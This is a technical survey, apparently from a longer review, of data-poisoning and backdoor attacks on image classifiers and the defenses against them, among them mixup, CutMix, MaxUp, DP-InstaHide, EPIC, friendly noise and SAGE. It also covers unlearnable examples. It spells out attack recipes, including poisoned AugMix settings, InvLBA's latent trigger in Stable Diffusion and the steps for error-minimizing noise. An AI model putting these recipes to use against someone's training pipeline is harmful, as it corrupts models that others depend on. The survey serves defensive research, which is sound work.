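$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\hat{B};\theta)-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\text{AugMix}_w(B);\theta)\big\|,$$

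where $B$ is a batch of clean images and $\hat{B}$ is a batch with an openly planted backdoor. This is gradient matching again, except that the attacker adjusts the settings of the augmentation and leaves the original images alone. Every resulting image is one that honest AugMix could have produced, and every label is correct.

After ten clean epochs, ten malicious batches of 128 images were enough for a success rate of 95.77% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 83.83% to 79.10%, and the search for suitable proportions noticeably slowed training, so a careful user might become suspicious. Rance and colleagues recommend checking the source code of augmentation libraries and the images and labels they produce, although only checking the code would help against the AugMix attack.

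### Poisoned image generators

Trainers with small datasets increasingly use image generators such as Stable Diffusion to produce extra training pictures. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes an attack on this practice called InvLBA. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed representation of the picture, from which it removes noise step by step. Partway through, at step 15 of 50, the attacker changes the representation $z$ to

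$$z'=(1+w)\,z+b,$$

with the same $w$ and $b$ for every poisoned picture. The attacker chooses them beforehand so that a surrogate classifier assigns the altered pictures to the target class. A cap on the size of the change and the remaining steps of the generator make the trigger hard to see. Twenty people who tried to find the poisoned picture among five were wrong 80.22% of the time, almost exactly the 80% expected from guessing.

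The experiments used six small datasets, with four generated pictures for every original and 20% of the target class's training pictures poisoned. InvLBA succeeded 71.74% of the time on average, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Earlier clean-label attacks did poorly in this setting, and most did worse on generated pictures than on natural ones. COMBAT, a recent attack, averaged 22.70% on natural pictures and 7.86% on generated ones, and Sleeper Agent never averaged above 5%.

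The paper attributes this to how well a clean model can still recognize a picture containing the trigger. If the picture remains easy to recognize, the network can learn its label with little reliance on the trigger. On ten ImageNet classes, a clean model's average confidence in the correct class was 0.33 for natural pictures with an older trigger, 0.45 for generated ones and 0.38 for generated ones with InvLBA's trigger. This can't be the whole explanation, because InvLBA's pictures were easier to recognize than the natural ones, yet its success rate on this dataset was 72.44%, compared with 40.89% for the best older attack on natural pictures.

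The paper tests InvLBA against DataElixir, a defense that uses another image generator to clean the training pictures, but not against mixup or CutMix. DataElixir lowered the attack's success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points, to between 51% and 82%, on the three datasets where the paper reports results.

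## Does input mixing come with any guarantee?

Mixing comes with a guarantee only if the trainer also adds random noise. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia et al.) proves this guarantee, but at the noise levels used in the paper's training runs, it puts no meaningful limit on what a poisoner can do. A useful guarantee requires so much noise that nothing is left of the images.

The theorem is about privacy. If nobody can tell from a trained model whether a particular example was in the training data, that example can't have changed the model much, even if it was poisoned. The idea of getting privacy from mixing came from InstaHide, an earlier method that had no such theorem and soon failed.

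### InstaHide and how it broke

*InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for hospitals to train a model together without revealing their patients' scans. To encode a private image, a hospital blends it with another private image and two or more public ones, using random weights. It then randomly flips the signs of the pixel values, which are scaled to run from −1 to 1. The result looks like colored static, yet a network can learn from it. On CIFAR-10, one version with four images per blend reached 90.7% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training and 72.0% for noisy-gradient training, which does have a privacy proof.

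Huang and colleagues knew that mixup alone isn't private. Two blends that share an image resemble each other more than two that don't, so an attacker can collect the blends containing one image and average them until the other images cancel out. Huang and colleagues added the sign flips to prevent this. They conjectured that an attacker would have to search through combinations of public images, about $10^{14}$ of them for four-way blends with a public set the size of ImageNet. Their argument for this covered only worst-case images, not ordinary photographs. They also published 5,000 encodings of 100 private images and challenged others to recover the originals.

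In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 private images. They first took the absolute value of every pixel, which lost no information because random flips had already made the signs meaningless. They then trained a neural network to recognize when two encodings shared a private image and used it to sort the encodings into groups, one for each original. They could read the blending weights almost directly from the mixed labels. Finally, they approximately solved the resulting system of equations by treating the public images as noise.

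The attack on the challenge took under an hour once the network had been trained. Blending more images made the attack work better, because the sum of many public images looks more like noise and averages out more cleanly. An image that a person can't recognize may therefore be easy to recover.

InstaHide nevertheless won second place in the Bell Labs Prize about a month later. The award was worth $50,000, according to Princeton University's *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*. In *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, Carlini (2020) put the cost of the attack at under $20 of rented computing. He mainly objected that the method's inventors had never defined the privacy they claimed, so there was nothing to disprove except the challenge.

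Huang and colleagues replied that the attack's running time grows with the cube of the dataset's size, and that it needs the encoded images. In the use they intended, an attacker would see only gradients computed from those images. These limits on the attack are fair, but they don't show that InstaHide is private. In *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found that adding ordinary augmentation to InstaHide defeated the first attack, then broke the augmented version with a new one.

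### Differential privacy

DP-InstaHide keeps the blending but replaces the sign flips with random noise. This allows a precise claim based on differential privacy, a standard limit on how much any one example can affect the output of a random procedure.

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one example. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $U$ of possible outputs,

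$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D)\in U]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D')\in U].$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy loss. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, adding or removing one person's scan changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 10%. At $\varepsilon=1$ the probability can change by a factor of up to 2.7, and at $\varepsilon=10$ by a factor of up to about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak.

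DP-InstaHide outputs a new training set of noisy blends. Any model trained only on those blends has the same guarantee, because further computation can't recover information that the noise removed.

### The theorem and its proof

Each released sample is the equal-weight average of $k$ images drawn at random from $n$, plus noise:

$$z=\frac{1}{k}\,(x_1+\dots+x_k)+\eta.$$

The noise $\eta$ comes from a Laplace distribution with scale $\sigma$, drawn independently for each pixel value. Distances between images are sums of absolute differences over all values, and the theorem measures them in units that make the largest possible distance 1. If the trainer releases $T$ samples, the privacy loss is

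$$\varepsilon = T\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{k}{n}\big(e^{1/(k\sigma)}-1\big)\Big)\;\le\;\frac{T}{k\sigma}.$$

To prove this, Borgnia and colleagues compare a dataset with a copy that lacks one image, $x_0$. A random blend contains $x_0$ with probability $k/n$. If it doesn't, the blend is generated in exactly the same way from both datasets.

If the blend does contain $x_0$, swapping in another image moves the average by at most $1/k$, because $x_0$ has a weight of $1/k$ and no two images are more than 1 apart. Moving the center of Laplace noise by a distance $s$ changes the probability density anywhere by a factor of at most $e^{s/\sigma}$, so the factor here is at most $e^{1/(k\sigma)}$. Averaging the two cases gives the expression inside the logarithm. The $T$ samples are independent, so their factors multiply and the logarithms add.

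Borgnia and colleagues conclude that $k$-way mixup makes the guarantee at least $k$ times stronger than noise alone. This is true of the simple bound $T/(k\sigma)$, but the exact formula shows a smaller improvement when the noise is strong. With $\sigma=1$ and $T=n=50{,}000$, the formula gives a loss of 1.72 without mixing, 1.14 with four-way mixing and 1.005 with 100-way mixing. Mixing reduces each image's contribution to a blend but also puts the image into more blends, and the two effects nearly cancel.

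### From privacy to a limit on poisoning

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, had already shown how a privacy guarantee limits poisoning. They give the attacker a cost, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. Let $J(D)$ be the expected cost after training on clean data and $J(\tilde D)$ the expected cost after the attacker has changed $l$ examples. If the cost is never negative,

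$$J(\tilde D)\;\ge\; e^{-l\varepsilon}\,J(D).$$

The proof changes the examples one at a time. Each change can alter the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $l$ changes can alter it by at most $e^{l\varepsilon}$. For costs that are never positive, the bound is $J(\tilde D)\ge e^{l\varepsilon}J(D)$. (*DP-InstaHide* restates this second case with some signs wrong.)

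Setting the cost to −1 when the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise turns the second bound into a limit on poison success:

$$\Pr[\text{success with } l \text{ poisons}]\;\le\; e^{l\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{same error on clean data}].$$

Suppose a cleanly trained model would give the target the attacker's label 1% of the time. With a privacy loss of $\varepsilon=1.1$, one poison can raise that to at most 3%, and the attacker needs at least four poisons to reach 50%. The guarantee is therefore useful only against a few poisons, while Witches' Brew normally uses 500 on CIFAR-10. Ruling out a 50% success rate against that many would require $\varepsilon$ below 0.008.

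### Working the numbers for CIFAR-10

A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ values. If each runs from 0 to 1, the largest distance between two images is 3,072, so noise of 16/255 per value has to be divided by 3,072 to fit the theorem's units, which gives $\sigma\approx 2\times10^{-5}$. The table shows the privacy loss, calculated from the exact formula, for four-way mixing and 50,000 released samples.

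| Average noise per value, as a multiple of the full brightness range | $\sigma$ in the theorem | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.063 (16/255) | 0.00002 | 612 million |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 38 million |
| 3,072 | 1 | 1.1 |

At 16/255, the noise is visible but a network can still learn from the images. At that level, the theorem guarantees only that a single poison multiplies the attacker's chance of success by at most $e^{612{,}000{,}000}$, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing the loss to 1.1 would take noise thousands of times larger than the difference between black and white, which would destroy any picture.

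The 50,000 samples also cover only one epoch, and Borgnia and colleagues trained for 40 epochs in their gradient-matching tests, with fresh blends and noise each time. The loss is proportional to $T$, so over 40 epochs even the value in the last row of the table rises to about 45. *DP-Mix* (2023), which adapts mixup to private training, similarly warns that making several augmented copies of each example beforehand compromises the usual privacy guarantee.

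The guarantee is still too weak to be useful under more generous assumptions. The theorem allows an attacker to replace an image with any other, but a clean-label poisoner may be limited to changing each value by 16/255, for example. If every image also appears in exactly four blends per epoch instead of a random number, the privacy loss for one poisoned image is 3,072 per epoch. Noise of 16/255 hides a change of 16/255 in a single value fairly well, with a loss of 1, but the losses add up over all 3,072 values in the image. The guarantee is weak as much because images contain so many values as because of how mixing works.

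### The labels get no noise

The theorem covers the blended images but not their labels, which DP-InstaHide mixes and then uses without noise. Suppose a dataset contains only cats and dogs, apart from one image labeled "truck". In a four-way blend, a label that is 25% truck proves that this image was in the dataset. Without it, that label would have probability zero, so no finite $\varepsilon$ satisfies the definition of differential privacy. The attack on InstaHide also used exact labels, reading the blending weights from them.

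The gap matters more when attackers change labels, as in the basic backdoor attack, than when they use clean-label poisons. If the attacker alters an image but keeps its label, the mixed labels stay the same and contain no information about the change, so the argument behind the simple bound $T/(k\sigma)$ still holds.

Treating the label as part of the data would close the gap. *NeuroMixGDP* (2022), a method for releasing private datasets, mixes an image's features and its label as a single vector and sets the noise level according to how much one example can change the result. Doing the same in DP-InstaHide would reduce its accuracy further.

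### What the noise did in practice

Noise of 16/255 is far too weak for the theorem's guarantee, but it still stopped adaptive gradient matching when combined with MaxUp. The theorem can't explain this because it applies to averages of randomly chosen images, whereas MaxUp selects copies by their loss.

For mixup, Borgnia and colleagues plotted the theoretical privacy loss beside the measured poison success for several noise levels and numbers of images per blend. Both tend to fall as the noise or the number of images increases, and they wrote that the theory predicted the results "surprisingly well". But the two agree only in direction, and dilution and smoother class boundaries would also produce this pattern, so the comparison is weak evidence that privacy is the reason the defense works.

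Other private training methods have also done better than their guarantees. Ma and colleagues attacked a simple private classifier with $\varepsilon=0.1$, trained on 317 artificial points. Even when the attacker could change every point, the quantity the attacker was trying to minimize fell only to 0.32, although the bound would have allowed it to fall almost to zero. They suggested that an analysis using more than the learner's privacy might give a tighter bound, or that their attack may have been too weak. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) notes that private neural networks have also sometimes resisted poisoning in settings where the theory doesn't apply.

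The attack that Borgnia and colleagues ran against DP-InstaHide may also have been too weak, and at the noise levels they used, the theorem doesn't guarantee protection against a stronger one. Trainers who use mixup, CutMix or MaxUp without noise get no guarantee from it either, because the privacy bound becomes infinite as $\sigma$ approaches zero. The evidence for the versions of the defense that people can actually use is therefore only empirical.

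Recent work on certified defenses gets its randomness from sources other than mixing images. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers attackers who change both the training data and the test input, as in a backdoor attack. Its defense adds noise to the test image and combines this with either noisy-gradient training or a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. It certifies predictions on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, provided both kinds of change stay within stated limits.

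## What does the protection cost, and how does it compare with other defenses?

Cutout, CutMix and two-way mixup lower accuracy by less than one percentage point and need almost no extra compute, but most targeted attacks still succeed against them when the attacker prepares for them. MaxUp protects much better but lowers accuracy by about six points. Several other defenses stop targeted poisons while losing less accuracy, though some need far more compute. CutMix did better against small patches than every filter researchers have tested alongside it.

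### Accuracy

Borgnia and colleagues also measured accuracy on clean images in their 2020 tests of Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack. The tests included noisy-gradient training, which limits the size of each training step's gradient and adds random noise to it so that a few images can't change the network much.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Points lost | Success, unprepared attacker | Success, prepared attacker |
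|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 92.1% | | 90% | 90% |
| Cutout | 91.6% | 0.4 | 60% | 81% |
| CutMix | 91.6% | 0.5 | 75% | 60% |
| Two-way mixup | 91.5% | 0.6 | 45% | 72% |
| Noisy gradients, weak noise | 91.3% | 0.8 | 77% | 86% |
| Four-way mixup | 87.5% | 4.6 | 5% | 55% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 86.1% | 6.0 | 5% | 20% |
| Noisy gradients, strong noise | 81.6% | 10.5 | 1% | 40% |

The phrase "Without an Accuracy Tradeoff" in the paper's title is roughly true of cutout, CutMix and two-way mixup, but a prepared attacker still beat each of them at least 60% of the time. MaxUp, which resisted attack best, raised the error rate from 7.9% to 14.0%, or about 600 more mistakes on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

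Defenses that reduced accuracy more didn't always protect better. Against a prepared attacker, four-way mixup did barely better than CutMix (11 of 20 attacks succeeded, compared with 12) but reduced accuracy ten times as much. Strong gradient noise reduced accuracy more than MaxUp and seems to have stopped fewer prepared attacks, although the difference (8 successful attacks compared with 4) could easily be chance.

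Short training may explain some of the lost accuracy. The networks trained for 40 epochs, and strong augmentation makes images harder to learn from, so its benefits tend to appear late in training. When Borgnia and colleagues trained for 80 epochs in the patch experiments of *DP-InstaHide*, CutMix raised accuracy from 94.3% to 95.1%. They don't report longer runs for four-way mixup or MaxUp, which lost the most accuracy.

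CutMix's largest accuracy gain, from 85% to 94%, came when the attacker had patched every image of one class. It only restored accuracy lost to the attack, so a similar gain shouldn't be expected on clean data.

Heavy augmentation without mixing can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the dataset. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), RandAugment raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.25% to 95.77% but lowered it on ImageNet from 69.48% to 68.85%. Style augmentation, which changes an image's colors and textures, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 15 percentage points. The 90.25% baseline is low for CIFAR-10, so gentler augmentation might have produced much of the same gain.

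### Compute

Mixup and CutMix combine images that are already loaded, so they add very little time to each training step. Geiping and colleagues timed a CIFAR-10 run at 16 minutes 45 seconds with CutMix and 16 minutes 47 seconds without it. Four-way mixup should take about as long, because the network still processes only one blend at a time.

MaxUp with four copies runs four forward passes per image instead of one, but still only one backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. An ordinary step therefore takes about as long as three forward passes, and a MaxUp step about as long as six. Training should take about twice as long, though this is a rough estimate, not a measurement.

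### Filtering out the poisons

A filter usually trains a network on the suspect data, removes images with unusual features, and trains a second network on the rest. Augmentation avoids the second training run.

Spectral signatures finds the direction in feature space along which the images vary most and removes the images that lie furthest along it. It works if the poisons cause much of that variation. Activation clustering splits the images in each class into two groups by their features and removes the smaller group. This relies on poisons clustering together. Deep k-NN relabels or removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbors in feature space.

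*DP-InstaHide* compares two of these filters with CutMix. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | No defense | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on 10% of a class | 45.6% | 48.3% | 44.0% | 7.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 60% | 65% | 55% | 10% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 65% | 60% | 45% | 15% |
| Poison Frogs | 80% | 70% | 45% | 5% |
| Convex Polytope | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% |

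In the patch test, activation clustering lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 89.4%. A filter can't help if the attacker has patched a whole class, because that class has no clean images left to keep. Against Witches' Brew, Borgnia and colleagues measured attack success rates of 95% with spectral signatures, 90% with Deep k-NN and 30% with activation clustering. Activation clustering did better there than two-way mixup or CutMix.

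Geiping and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested three filters against 4×4 patches on 5% of CIFAR-10. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and Deep k-NN each lowered attack success by at most three points, while CutMix lowered it to about 26%. Spectral signatures and activation clustering also each reduced accuracy by more than ten points, and Deep k-NN took 2 hours 46 minutes.

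Filters can do much better when the victim trains only a new final layer. In another test, Geiping and colleagues used 500 Bullseye Polytope poisons, which surround the target in feature space. The attack succeeded every time without a defense and never after filtering with spectral signatures or activation clustering, each of which lowered accuracy by less than one point. Hundreds of poisons around one target are easy to spot as a group. Geiping and colleagues also set the spectral signatures filter using the number of poisons, which a real defender wouldn't know.

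### Defenses that work during training

EPIC, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2022, drops suspicious images during training. Every few epochs, it picks representative images from each class, assigns every other image to the representative with the most similar gradient, and drops any representative with no other image assigned to it. Effective poisons tend to be isolated this way because their gradients move toward the target's gradient from different starting points.

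Geiping and colleagues' defense trains the network on simulated poisons. At each step, it treats some images in the batch as targets and uses five rounds of gradient matching to turn the others into poisons. The network then trains on the whole batch with the correct labels and so learns to resist the attack.

Yang and colleagues tested both methods against Witches' Brew under nearly the same conditions as the 2020 mixing tests. The table combines the two sets of results, all for an attacker who hadn't prepared for the defense being tested.

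| Defense | Poison success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 92.0% |
| Two-way mixup | 45% | 91.5% |
| EPIC, 10% of images as representatives | 10% | 91.2% |
| Simulated poisons, half of each batch | 10% | 90.6% |
| EPIC, 20% of images as representatives | 0% | 89.1% |
| Simulated poisons, three quarters of each batch | 0% | 88.0% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 86.1% |

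With about 20 runs per row, attack success rates of 0%, 5% and 10% are too close to rank. The accuracies differ more clearly. EPIC's milder setting lowers accuracy by about one point, while four-way mixup lowers it by almost five for similar protection.

EPIC is also fast. In a test with a budget of 8/255, Yang and colleagues measured 22 minutes for its milder setting, compared with 15 minutes for ordinary training and 2 hours 26 minutes for the stronger version of simulated poisons. They report no test of an attack designed to beat EPIC, but argue that such an attack would need a great deal of computation to keep the poisons' gradients close together throughout training.

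The evidence on this point is better for simulated poisons. Geiping and colleagues let the attacker train the surrogate with the same defense, and Witches' Brew still failed in all 20 runs, with clean accuracy at 88.3%. With MaxUp, 4 of 20 attacks prepared against it succeeded, and clean accuracy was 86.1%. Chance would produce a difference in attack success that large about 11% of the time, so simulated poisons may not protect better, but they did reduce accuracy less. Training with them took about 4 hours 14 minutes on that hardware, sixteen times as long as ordinary training.

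"Friendly noise", from Liu and colleagues, changes every training image instead of removing any. After five epochs, it looks for the largest change to each image $x_i$ that hardly affects the network's prediction:

$$\epsilon_i=\arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\zeta}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\epsilon)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i)\big)-\lambda\|\epsilon\|_2.$$

The first term measures how much the prediction changes, and the second rewards a larger change. $\zeta$ caps the change to any pixel. The method keeps this noise for the rest of training and adds new random noise each time the network processes the image.

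In Liu and colleagues' 80-epoch test against Witches' Brew, three defenses each reduced poison success from 75% to 0%. Accuracy was 93.5% without a defense. It fell to 91.5% with friendly noise combined with random noise, which took 37 minutes, to 90.0% with EPIC, which took 48 minutes, and to 91.3% with training on simulated poisons, which took four and a half hours.

Friendly noise also did much better than mixup against Sleeper Agent, the backdoor attack based on gradient matching. Friendly noise cut the attack's success rate from 83% to 22% with 89.8% accuracy, while mixup left it at 70% with 91.3% accuracy. Friendly noise did badly when the victim trained only a final layer, where Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 35% of the time and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 79.4%.

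Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot prepare for the defense's random noise, because even the simplest noise has $2^p$ possible patterns for an image with $p$ pixels. But an attacker can average over a sample of patterns without trying them all, which weakens the argument. When Liu and colleagues adapted the Sleeper Agent attack to account for noise, its success rate against the defense rose from 22% to 31%, a difference well within the margin of error.

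### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*SAGE* has the broadest recent comparison, which covers seven attacks but no augmentation defense. Its own method starts from a few expert-checked training images, by default 20 clean and two poisoned. It compares each remaining image with these in the feature space of a separately trained network, and removes any image that it estimates is at least 50% likely to be poisoned.

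SAGE and EPIC both reduced the success rate of Witches' Brew attacks at 16/255 from 95% to 5%. SAGE removed about 900 training images, while EPIC removed about 20,000, or 40% of the training set. Deep k-NN removed only 225 images and reduced the success rate to 10%, a far better result than in earlier tests.

The accuracy figures from this test are hard to interpret. Accuracy was 94.9% without a defense and 90.1% with Deep k-NN, but removing 225 of 50,000 images can hardly lower accuracy by almost five points. The defended networks may have trained under different settings, which could also have weakened the attack. If so, the test overstates both the loss of accuracy from these defenses and their benefit.

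Finding and confirming two poisons may also be difficult. *SAGE* cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons with altered images and unchanged labels. Even when the defense had two confirmed poisons, three recent backdoor attacks that carefully choose which images to poison succeeded 27% to 46% of the time. One rival filter reduced attack success to 7% to 10%, but left clean accuracy at only 46% to 55%. One of the three attacks uses a patch, so it would be a natural test for CutMix.

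*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) compares defenses that clean the images themselves. Its method uses a network to rebuild each image from a fixed set of 512 learned codes, which are too coarse to preserve most of the poison. The Witches' Brew attack succeeded 44% of the time without a defense and never after this cleaning, with accuracy at 92.8%. Friendly noise also stopped every attack, with accuracy at 91.2%, while EPIC let 10% of attacks succeed, with accuracy at 85.1%. The researchers don't report a test against an attacker who knew about the cleaning, and they didn't test mixup or CutMix.

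EPIC's accuracy in that comparison is well below the 92.5% that Yang and colleagues reported for their own 200-epoch run. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, so small differences in any of these comparisons deserve little weight.

### When mixing is already part of training

Many people who train image classifiers use mixing to improve accuracy, not to defend against poisoning. *$S^{2}$-FracMix* (2026), which proposes another mixing method, describes CutMix and several of its successors as widely used. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares networks trained with different methods, including mixup, RandAugment and AugMix.

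Most attack papers test their attacks on a victim who uses only flips and crops. *SAGE* still did so in its 2026 backdoor experiments. Their success rates may therefore overstate the danger to someone with a modern training recipe. This is most likely for attacks that use small patches, because CutMix weakens them so much.

Mixing probably weakens other attacks less. Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent both succeeded about 70% of the time or more against a form of mixing that the attacker hadn't planned for, and attackers can easily plan for a popular recipe. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) calls the effect of augmentation on poisoning attacks "unpredictable" and asks for more research. Attack papers could resolve much of this uncertainty by reporting results with mixing as well as with flips and crops.

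### Larger images and text

Evidence on larger images is limited. For mixing against targeted poisons, it is mainly Borgnia and colleagues' ten runs per setting on ImageNet. They report no accuracy for those runs, so how much accuracy mixing loses there is unknown.

Researchers have tested some rival defenses on TinyImageNet, with conflicting results. Yang and colleagues found that EPIC reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 40% to 0% on ten poisoned datasets, while accuracy fell from 61.8% to 57.5%. In *SAGE*, which used 20 datasets, EPIC left the success rate at 30% and lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 55.7%. SAGE's method reduced the success rate to 10% with no loss of accuracy, although it found only about half the poisons.

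Text needs a different kind of augmentation, because averaging two sentences word by word makes no sense. *NCL* (2023) addresses backdoors in text from an untrusted supplier, where the attacker inserts trigger words and changes labels. The trainer has no trusted data but controls training. The defense combines noise-based augmentation with contrastive learning, which trains a model to give related examples similar representations. It doesn't mix examples, so its results aren't evidence about mixup or CutMix. Published tests of input mixing against poisoned text are hard to find.

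## Why do mixup and CutMix fail against unlearnable examples?

Mixup and CutMix barely help against unlearnable examples, which are training images that a data owner has perturbed so that models learn little from them. The owner usually perturbs every image, so the model trainer has no clean ones to mix in. The added noise is also an easy pattern that predicts the label, and mixing blends the noise in the same proportions as the labels, so it still predicts them. In a 2026 test of eight kinds of noise on CIFAR-10, mixup, CutMix and cutout never raised accuracy above 28%, compared with about 96% on clean data. Augmentation that changes colors and brightness recovers more of the lost accuracy, though usually not all of it.

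### How data owners make the noise

The best-known kind is the noise that Huang and colleagues designed to minimize the training loss, called error-minimizing noise. To make it, the owner solves

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le 8/255}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the noise on image $x_i$ and $f_\theta$ is a surrogate network. On CIFAR-10 the procedure is:

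1. Train the surrogate for ten steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed and adjust the noise on every image in 20 small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Clip any change that exceeds 8/255.
3. Repeat until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images.

The surrogate gets little training in each round, so much of the drop in loss comes from the noise. The whole process takes about 60% as long as normal model training. Class-wise noise, which adds one pattern to all images of a class, takes less computation. But a trainer who obtains the original version of one image could work out the pattern and subtract it from the rest of the class.

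Unlearnable examples can also use other kinds of noise. Targeted adversarial noise makes a trained network classify each image as a wrong class, so a new model learns to connect that class's features with the image's actual label. Neural-tangent noise consists of changes predicted to raise the error on clean images, based on a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks train. Autoregressive noise computes each pixel's change from those of its neighbors by a fixed rule and, according to *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022), needs neither optimization nor a surrogate model. One-pixel noise changes a single pixel, using the same position and color for every image of a class.

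### Nothing clean to mix in

Mixup and CutMix can't dilute the perturbations in unlearnable examples when every image they blend is perturbed. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) notes that existing unlearnable-example attacks usually need to perturb all the data to work.

Huang and colleagues found that unlearnable examples quickly lose their effect when some of the training data is clean. With 80% of CIFAR-10 perturbed, a network reached 86.9% accuracy. A network trained only on the clean 20% reached 84.3%, so the perturbed images added very little but did not lower accuracy.

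Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, offer an explanation. They found that the average gradients from clean and perturbed images point in nearly perpendicular directions. If a share $\alpha$ of the data is perturbed and the learning rate is $\eta$, one small training step changes the loss on clean images by about

$$-\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}\|^2.$$

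The perturbed images drop out of this expression, and the clean ones keep lowering the loss. At $\alpha=1$ nothing is left to lower it.

An owner who controls only one class can still protect it. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) added error-minimizing noise only to CIFAR-10's airplanes. Accuracy on airplanes fell from 95.9% to 2.2%, while accuracy on the other classes was 95.4%. Mixing would combine the protected airplanes with clean images of other classes, but not with clean airplanes. The trainer would do better to look for airplanes elsewhere, because the protection holds only if the trainer can't get similar unprotected pictures, as Jiang, Diao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*.

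### Why the shortcut survives mixing

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave each noise pattern the label of its image and trained a linear classifier on the patterns alone. It classified every pattern correctly for four of the five kinds of noise they tried, and 91.5% for the fifth. The same kind of classifier reached only 49.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The researchers then made simple, linearly separable patterns without a surrogate network, and these protected data about as well as the carefully optimized noise.

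Suppose, then, that a linear map $W$ turns each noise pattern into its label, so that $W\delta_i=y_i$, and gives roughly zero for the pictures themselves. Mixup trains on

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda(x_i+\delta_i)+(1-\lambda)(x_j+\delta_j).$$

Because $W$ is linear,

$$W\tilde{x}\;\approx\;\lambda W\delta_i+(1-\lambda)W\delta_j\;=\;\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j\;=\;\tilde{y}.$$

The same map $W$ that takes the original noise to the original labels also takes the mixed noise to the mixed label. In a blend of three quarters cat and one quarter truck, the cat noise shrinks from 8/255 to at most 6/255 and the truck noise to at most 2/255. $W$ returns 0.75 cat and 0.25 truck, which matches the mixed label. A network can therefore reach the lowest possible mixup loss without using the picture. A clean test image has no noise, so this shortcut gives the network no information about its class.

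The same algebra works for any number of images, so four-way mixup should fail too, although it did well against Witches' Brew when the attacker hadn't prepared for it.

The argument is only approximate for CutMix. It holds if the evidence for the label is spread evenly over the image, as it is with a striped backdoor trigger. Cutout's usual square removes at most a quarter of the noise. One-pixel noise should behave differently, because a CutMix box contains either the whole signal or none of it. CutMix might therefore weaken one-pixel noise just as it weakens a small patch trigger, but the comparisons below don't include one-pixel noise.

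The derivation assumes that $W$ reproduces each label exactly, whereas a classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score. Class-wise noise comes closest to meeting this assumption. CIFAR-10 has only ten class-wise patterns, each with 3,072 values, so a linear map that sends each pattern exactly to its label almost always exists. When each of the 50,000 images has its own pattern, a linear map fits the labels less exactly, and mixup can disrupt the fit more. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that mixup raised accuracy from 16.4% to only 17.6% against class-wise noise, but from 19.9% to 58.5% against separate noise for each image.

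Liu and colleagues tested whether networks use the shortcut by adding noise from randomly chosen training images to clean test images. Networks predicted the label that belonged to the noise 88.5% of the time when trained on neural-tangent noise and 99.5% of the time when trained on autoregressive noise. The rate was only 18.0% for robust error-minimizing noise, a variant made to withstand training on adversarially altered images. That noise seems to depend on the image it was made for, so the simple shortcut explanation fits it less well.

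### Noise that a linear classifier can't read

Autoregressive noise also complicates the explanation. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a linear network could fit only 42.1% of its patterns, compared with 99.3% for error-minimizing noise. Yet a ResNet-18 trained with mixup on data containing autoregressive noise reached only 16.2% accuracy.

The noise's effect depends on the network. A plain two-layer network scored 56.8% when trained on the noisy data, about the same as its 56.2% with clean data. LeNet-5, a small, old convolutional network, fell from 80.7% to 73.3%, and ResNet-18 fell from 94.5% to 17.4%.

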